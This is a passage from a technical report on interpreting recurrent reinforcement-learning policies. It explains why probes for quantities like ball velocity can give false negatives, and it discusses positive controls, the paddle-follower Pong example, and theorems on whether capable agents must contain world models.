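where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $o$ is a gate whose entries lie between 0 and 1. If a cell entry is 2 and its gate is 0.01, the corresponding entry of $h$ is only 0.0096. The network can keep a value in $c$ for hundreds of steps and open the gate only when the value is needed. Until then, a probe on $h$ may find nothing.

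Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs over LSTMs partly because an LSTM has two vectors to intervene on. When Chen and Liu repeated their test on an LSTM, they tracked both $h$ and $c$, 384 numbers in all, even though only $h$ feeds that network's decoder. A probe should likewise receive both vectors, concatenated. Adding them, as in the study of the Rubik's Cube policy, can discard information.

The same problem arises in networks with several layers. *What Do World Models Learn in RL* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained to predict frames of Pong and Breakout. One of them, DIAMOND, generates each frame by removing noise from an image. It compresses the image through several encoder stages to a bottleneck, then expands it through decoder stages. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, linear probes had an $R^2$ as low as −1.45 in the early encoder stages but 0.81 at the bottleneck.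 At one decoder stage, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe 0.91. Someone who fitted only a linear probe at that stage would have concluded that DIAMOND does not represent the ball's position.

### Tests too weak to find anything

A probe may also fail because the experiment is weak, for example because the target hardly varies. Suppose a memory estimates an object's mass with an error variance of 0.01 kg². If masses range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 kg, their variance is 0.083, and the best linear $R^2$ is 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.01) = 0.89. If they range only from 0.95 to 1.05 kg, the $R^2$ drops to 0.08, even though the memory's estimates are just as accurate, because there is little variance to explain.

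A second weakness is too few episodes. Suppose a probe predicts whether an object is heavy or light, the two are equally common, and the probe is right in 52% of 400 independent test episodes. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{400}} = 0.025,$$

so the 95% interval is about 47% to 57%. This result is compatible with pure guessing and also with a modest amount of information. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 52% from guessing, the experimenter would need about 4,900 test episodes.

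Recording more steps from each episode doesn't solve the problem. Steps from one episode resemble each other, so 100 of them may contain hardly more evidence than one. With 100 steps per episode there are 40,000 memory states, and treating them as independent would wrongly shrink the margin from 5 points to half a point. The experimenter should instead calculate the interval by resampling whole episodes. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the test. If there are too few training episodes, the probe will be poor, and its accuracy will understate what the memory contains. Plotting the probe's accuracy against the number of training episodes shows whether it is still rising.

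The third weakness is a poor regulariser, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. In Zhang's controls, for example, a linear probe on the raw pixels of Breakout had an $R^2$ of −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position. Yet the pixels must contain this information, because a linear probe scored 0.83 on the output of the encoder of IRIS, the other world model, and that encoder receives only a frame's pixels.

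Part of the failure may come from the form the information takes, since the encoder transforms the pixels nonlinearly. But always guessing the average would score 0, so a score of −1.31 means the probe had learned patterns that didn't hold in the test data. Each frame has at least 4,096 pixel values, and each probe had 8,000 training frames. Zhang used the same penalty for every representation. With shuffled labels, where there is nothing to learn, the probe scored −0.51, another sign that the penalty was too weak. The weak penalty also makes the untrained-network control's score of −1.21 hard to interpret. The remedy is to choose the penalty's strength separately for each representation, using episodes set aside from the training data.

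### Positive controls

All these problems are easier to notice if the experimenter runs the same procedure on information known to be present. In a recurrent policy, the simplest such positive control is a quantity the policy must remember, such as the previous action if the policy needs it. A probe that can't find that quantity is unlikely to find anything subtler. Success shows only that the procedure can detect an easy target, so the control is more useful if it resembles the real target in how much it varies and how long the network has to remember it.

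The experimenter can also train a network of the same architecture to output the target quantity, then apply the probe to that network. Allchin's supervised GRU, which tracked parity perfectly, is a control of this kind. If the probe recovers the quantity from the trained control but not from the policy, that is evidence that the networks themselves differ.

That difference may still come from how the networks encode the information. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained without feedback make a good positive control, with the same task, size and probes as the others. Linear probes read them well but almost completely failed on the networks with feedback. Those networks solved the task just as well, so the probes' failure was a false negative even though the positive control had succeeded. Planting a target also biases the control, because a network trained to produce the target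 through a linear output layer will make it linearly readable by the time it has to answer.

A trained world model is a third option, since predicting the next frame usually requires knowing where things are. In Zhang's study, the best linear probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. In Pong, linear probes for the ball's position scored 0.97 and 0.98. These scores show that the probes can find a small moving object. The models are less useful as controls for memory, because a single frame shows the ball's position. IRIS's transformer, which combines frames, raised the Breakout score only from 0.83 to 0.85. A control for a history-dependent quantity should use the ball's velocity, or its position after several blank frames.

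*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) probed a Mamba language model that had to recall a person's profession from a list of entries. For comparison, an easier version of the task marked the relevant entry with a flag. Probes recovered the profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the entry was flagged. The lower scores without flags are therefore unlikely to come from a generally faulty probe. The paper concludes that the model failed to store the information properly, but the scores could also be lower because the model encoded the profession less linearly without flags.

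Positive controls can also measure a probe's sensitivity. The experimenter can add the target to the recorded memory states along a random direction, increasing its strength until the probe detects it. If the probe fails on the original states, the experimenter can then rule out linear codes stronger than that limit, which is more precise than concluding that the information is absent.

### How powerful should a probe be?

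Most of these examples favour more powerful probes, which miss fewer codes. The usual objection is that a powerful probe may compute the quantity itself rather than read it from the network. Researchers have argued about this for years, and the Othello results give each side some support. The nonlinear probes correctly indicated that the network represented the board, when linear probes had suggested otherwise. But they had to combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it was, and their success hid the fact that the network uses the simpler description, "mine or yours".

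Advocates of nonlinear probes point out that neural networks are nonlinear, so they have no obvious reason to store everything linearly. A linear probe can also underestimate what a memory holds even when the memory stores everything linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can recover even when every feature has its own direction.

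Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, make the strongest case for limiting flexibility. They studied interventions that transform a network's activations with an invertible function, swap part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, and transform it back. If the output changes as it would if the network were running a particular algorithm, researchers often conclude that the network implements that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible function can match any network to any algorithm. In language models with random weights, they found functions that passed the test perfectly for a grammatical task the models could not do.

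Their proof concerns these functions, not probes themselves, but it implies that an experimenter can't defend a very flexible decoder merely by showing that edits made through it work, because the decoder's flexibility may also explain why they work. In their experiments, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity required may be a more informative measure than the final score.

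A probe designed for one code may not show whether a network uses that code. The onion probe recovered 96% of sequences even from the networks without feedback, which store them linearly. The onion edits distinguished the two kinds of network better, working 87% of the time on networks with feedback and 41% of the time on those without.

How powerful a probe should be depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. An experimenter who wants to show that a policy has estimated a quantity should use a simple probe, so that little of the computation can come from the probe. But a simple probe can fail even when the information is there, so showing that the quantity is absent requires trying progressively more powerful probes, with enough data to train them. If one of them succeeds, running the same probe on the raw history, as for the window ceiling, shows how well it could compute the quantity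 without the policy's hidden state.

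## What follows when the information is absent

Suppose an experimenter has ruled out false negatives and is confident that a Pong policy's memory does not contain the ball's velocity. The failed probe then supports the conclusion that the network does not represent velocity. It does not support the broader conclusion that the network does not combine information over time, or the even broader one that it has no world model.

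A network can combine information over time and still lack the quantity the experimenter chose. A quadrotor policy might work out its ratio of thrust to weight from its recent movements without estimating its mass separately. The Rubik's Cube policy may be another case, since probes recovered the cube's size from its memory but little about its mass. To show that a policy makes no use of its history, an experimenter needs a broader test, such as swapping hidden states between histories that end in the same observation. If the swaps never change the policy's actions, its memory has no effect on them.

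A world model doesn't require memory either. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, Bush and colleagues found plans even in an agent without recurrence. A world model can also have gaps, or take a different form from the one the experimenter looked for. For instance, researchers did not find a clear floor plan in the memory of a navigation agent with a depth camera, but the agent may still have had a sparser map.

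### A paddle that follows the ball

A Pong policy can play adequately without the ball's velocity by moving its paddle towards the ball's current height in every frame. Suppose the court is 30 units high and the ball takes 10 steps to arrive. The paddle can move at most 2 units after each frame, and it hits the ball if its centre is within 3 units of the ball. Both start at height 10, and the ball moves upward, bouncing off the top and bottom walls.

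| Ball's vertical speed | Ball arrives at | Paddle ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | Hit |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | Hit |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | Miss |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | Miss |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Hit |

At speed 4, the paddle follows the ball upward and is still too high when the ball comes back down. At speed 6, it hits the ball by luck, because a second bounce brings the ball back to the paddle. A policy that used velocity could hit all five balls, since none arrives more than 20 units from the paddle's starting height.

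If a policy trains only on slow balls, knowing the velocity adds almost nothing to its reward, so one should expect a null result. The null result also suggests what strategy the policy uses, from which one can predict which balls it will miss. An experimenter can test this by playing balls of many speeds and comparing the policy's hits and misses with the follower's, shot by shot. Balls like the one at speed 6 are especially useful, because a policy that simply failed on unfamiliar speeds would not be expected to miss at speed 4 and hit at speed 6.

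A second test uses pairs of situations in which the ball and paddle are in the same positions but the ball moves in opposite directions. A follower makes the same move in both. The experimenter can also let the paddle move 4 units per frame, which should turn the miss at speed 4 into a hit.

Retraining the policy on fast balls would show why velocity was missing. If the misses disappear and a probe can now decode velocity, the network could represent it all along, but the original training didn't require it to. The experimenter should doubt the probe's null result if the original policy already hits balls that a policy that only follows the ball's current position should miss, because it must then encode velocity or a substitute, such as a predicted landing point.

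### World models with parts missing

A model can be badly wrong and still help a policy. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) gives the example of balancing a pole on a cart. A controller designed for equations of motion chosen almost at random will often balance the real pole.

A one-number version shows why. Let $x$ be the pole's tilt, which grows by 20% per step unless a push $u$ corrects it:

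$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t.$$

A designer who wrongly believes that the tilt grows by 80% per step might choose $u_t = -1.8\,x_t$, expecting the pole to be upright after one step. The real tilt becomes $1.2x - 1.8x = -0.6x$. The pole swings to the other side, but each swing is 40% smaller than the last, so the pole settles upright. A controller designed this way works for any believed growth factor between 0.2 and 2.2.

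Freeman and colleagues also trained models without a prediction objective. At each step, their agent received the real observation with some probability. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, which took the previous observation and action as input. Training adjusted both networks only to increase reward. On the harder task of swinging the pole up, agents could still succeed when they saw only a tenth of the frames. In one of the learned models, the pole balanced at an angle instead of upright. Agents that saw most of the frames didn't learn a model, since they didn't need one.

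In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model predicted what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left, and this was enough for the task. An experimenter who tested only leftward moves would have missed these predictions and been wrong to conclude that the network had learned no rules.

A system with a dedicated prediction module can perform well even when that module predicts poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on simple control tasks. They had each system predict its own internal state several steps ahead and compared this with the state it inferred from the real observations. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could solve the tasks despite inaccurate predictions. When TD-MPC2 learned the cart-pole task from images, its predictions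 ten steps ahead had an $R^2$ of only 0.30. Supplying the true velocities raised this to 0.81 but hardly changed its reward.

These tests used random actions, so some of the errors may have occurred in situations that a skilled controller rarely meets. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, not as a general rule. Accuracy mattered more for the third system, LeWM, which plans its actions with its model. With images, it earned little reward on the cart-pole task despite a ten-step $R^2$ of 0.97.

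They also showed that probes can succeed even when a model's transition rules are faulty. When they added noise to the transitions of an otherwise perfect model, probes still recovered the state perfectly, but reward fell.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

If every capable agent must contain a world model, as some argue, then a probe that finds none in a capable agent must have missed it.

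The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by responding to what they sense, without building representations. The paddle that follows the ball works this way, because it reads the ball's height from each new frame. The approach depends on the agent being able to sense the relevant facts when it needs them, and it cannot sense a ball behind a screen.

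An early argument against Brooks's view is Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which they claimed shows that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. The theorem's notion of a model is so loose that a policy which always takes the same action can count. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result, that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs and updating them. But the observer supplies this model, and it may be trivial. For example, one could describe the follower as believing that the ball will arrive at its current height. The result therefore gives an experimenter no reason to expect a policy to encode velocity.

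Richens and colleagues, in *General agents contain world models*, make a much more precise argument. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and acts without randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching one state and then reaching another on the very next step. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
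- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The theorem shows how to recover the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The experimenter asks the agent to take $a$ many times, returning to $s$ between attempts, and to reach $s'$ either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent's first move shows which alternative it has chosen. The experimenter then changes $r$ and asks again.

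For example, suppose there are ten attempts and $P$ is 0.7. When $r$ is 6, reaching $s'$ more than 6 times has a probability of 0.65, so an optimal agent chooses "more than". When $r$ is 7, reaching it at most 7 times has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches to "at most". A switch at this point is possible only if $P$ is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range, while an imperfect agent may switch early or late, which widens it. In general, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

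$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.23 for goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000. For a rare transition with $P = 0.01$, the error bound at depth 100 is 0.015, which is larger than $P$. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the transition ever happens. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

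The bound is useless for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover anything about an individual transition probability from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve on its next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

Few of the recurrent policies in this report meet the theorem's conditions. A Pong policy has a single objective. A blind navigation agent receives a new goal in each episode, but every goal has depth 1 and the agent can't see the walls. The theorem also assumes full observability, which matters even more. An agent that sees the full state of Pong receives the ball's velocity as an input, so the theorem can't show that a policy without that input must remember it.

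### A model that behaviour reveals but a probe does not

Even for an agent that meets all the conditions, the theorem doesn't imply that a probe will succeed. Richens and colleagues infer that the model must be encoded in the agent's activations, since the activations determine the policy. But their procedure combines the agent's responses to many goals. In the example with ten attempts, $P$ shows up only in the value of $r$ at which the agent's choice changes. An agent could make all these choices from a table that lists the right first move for every goal. While it pursued any one goal, its activations might reflect only one entry in the table and wouldn't have to represent 0.7.

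A probe also learns only from variation, so it can't learn to detect a transition probability that is the same in every episode. The network's weights can encode such a rule, while its hidden state tracks quantities that change, such as the ball's velocity. A theorem about the rules therefore can't overturn a null result about velocity.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite mismatch is also possible. An agent might have a good model but plan badly with it, so their procedure could fail where a probe would succeed.

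In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher and colleagues recover a model from an agent's estimates of future reward. In a maze where each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.9, every square three steps from the goal has a value of 0.73. If an action could lead to either of two such squares, the values don't show which one it leads to. A second goal helps distinguish the squares if they are at different distances from it. Their method, P-learning, starts with guessed transition rules and adjusts them until they agree with the agent's estimates for all of its goals.

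They applied the method to an agent that had learned to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to four positions. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies could bring the arm's joints to a target velocity almost optimally, although the original agent had never had a velocity goal. This is good evidence that the agent's value estimates contained usable rules of motion.

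In another task, a car has to climb a hill. One agent trained on position goals and another on velocity goals. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true rules. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had learned similar models, but the same extraction method produced both recovered models and could have introduced the same errors.

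These agents observed velocity directly, and the paper does not cover partially observable tasks, so it provides no evidence that a recurrent policy must remember velocity. It does support the idea that a network can contain rules that no linear probe would find, since P-learning has to search for rules that fit the values of many states and goals.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents with limited observations. The goals still refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Because the agent has unlimited time, it can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by choosing an alternative on its first move and then acting at random. It needs to know $P$ for the first move, but it never needs to use or remember an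 observation. The result holds even if all states look identical, so it gives no reason to expect any particular quantity in the hidden state. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying environment.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) obtains a result that does apply to memory, using bets about future observations. For example, an agent might bet on whether the ball will be in the top half of the screen five steps from now if the paddle stays still. Suppose two equally common histories end in the same frame, but the probability that the ball will be in the top half is 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way in both cases.

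Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. Here a wrong bet has a regret of $1 - 0.1/0.9 = 0.89$. An agent that can't tell the histories apart gets half its bets wrong on average, so its average regret is 0.44. Any agent with a lower average regret on this pair must have different memories after the two histories.

This supports a weaker version of the argument that the probe must be at fault. A policy doesn't have to represent the ball's velocity to hit slow balls well, because, as Nayebi points out, no theorem guarantees that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. But if a policy hits balls that it could hit only by anticipating them, its memory must distinguish histories that call for different moves. A null result for velocity is then suspicious, but it could still be correct, because the memory might contain a landing point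 instead, and the theorem doesn't require either quantity to be linearly decodable.

### How to report a null result

Before drawing a conclusion from a failed probe, an experimenter can take six steps:

1. Find out whether the task needs the quantity. Train two policies without memory, and give one of them the quantity as an extra input. If both earn the same reward, there was little reason for a recurrent policy to learn it.
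2. Estimate the window ceiling, with a window that covers the whole episode.
3. Run the same probing procedure on a positive control.
4. Report an interval for the probe's score. "$R^2$ between −0.02 and 0.04" is more informative than "not significant".
5. Check for false negatives with other kinds of probe and other definitions of the quantity.
6. Test the policy in situations where the right action depends on the quantity, as with the fast balls in Pong.

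The narrowest conclusion depends on how these checks turn out.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The window ceiling is no higher than the observation baseline | The history may not contain the quantity, so the null reveals little about the network |
| The probe fails on the positive control | The method is too weak to support a conclusion |
| All the probes fail, and the policy acts as if it lacks the quantity | The network probably does not represent the quantity in this task |
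| All the probes fail, but the policy acts as if it has the quantity | The network probably represents it, or a substitute, in a form the probes missed |
| Swapping memories never changes the policy's actions | The policy does not use its history in the situations tested |

None of these results shows that a network has no world model, because that claim also covers rules and parts of the environment that nobody tested. Failure at many tasks that require planning would be evidence, but a network that uses a good model poorly could fail them too. For the paddle, the experimenter could report that the policy follows the ball's current height, that no probe recovered velocity with an $R^2$ above a stated limit, and that the policy misses the balls this strategy would miss.
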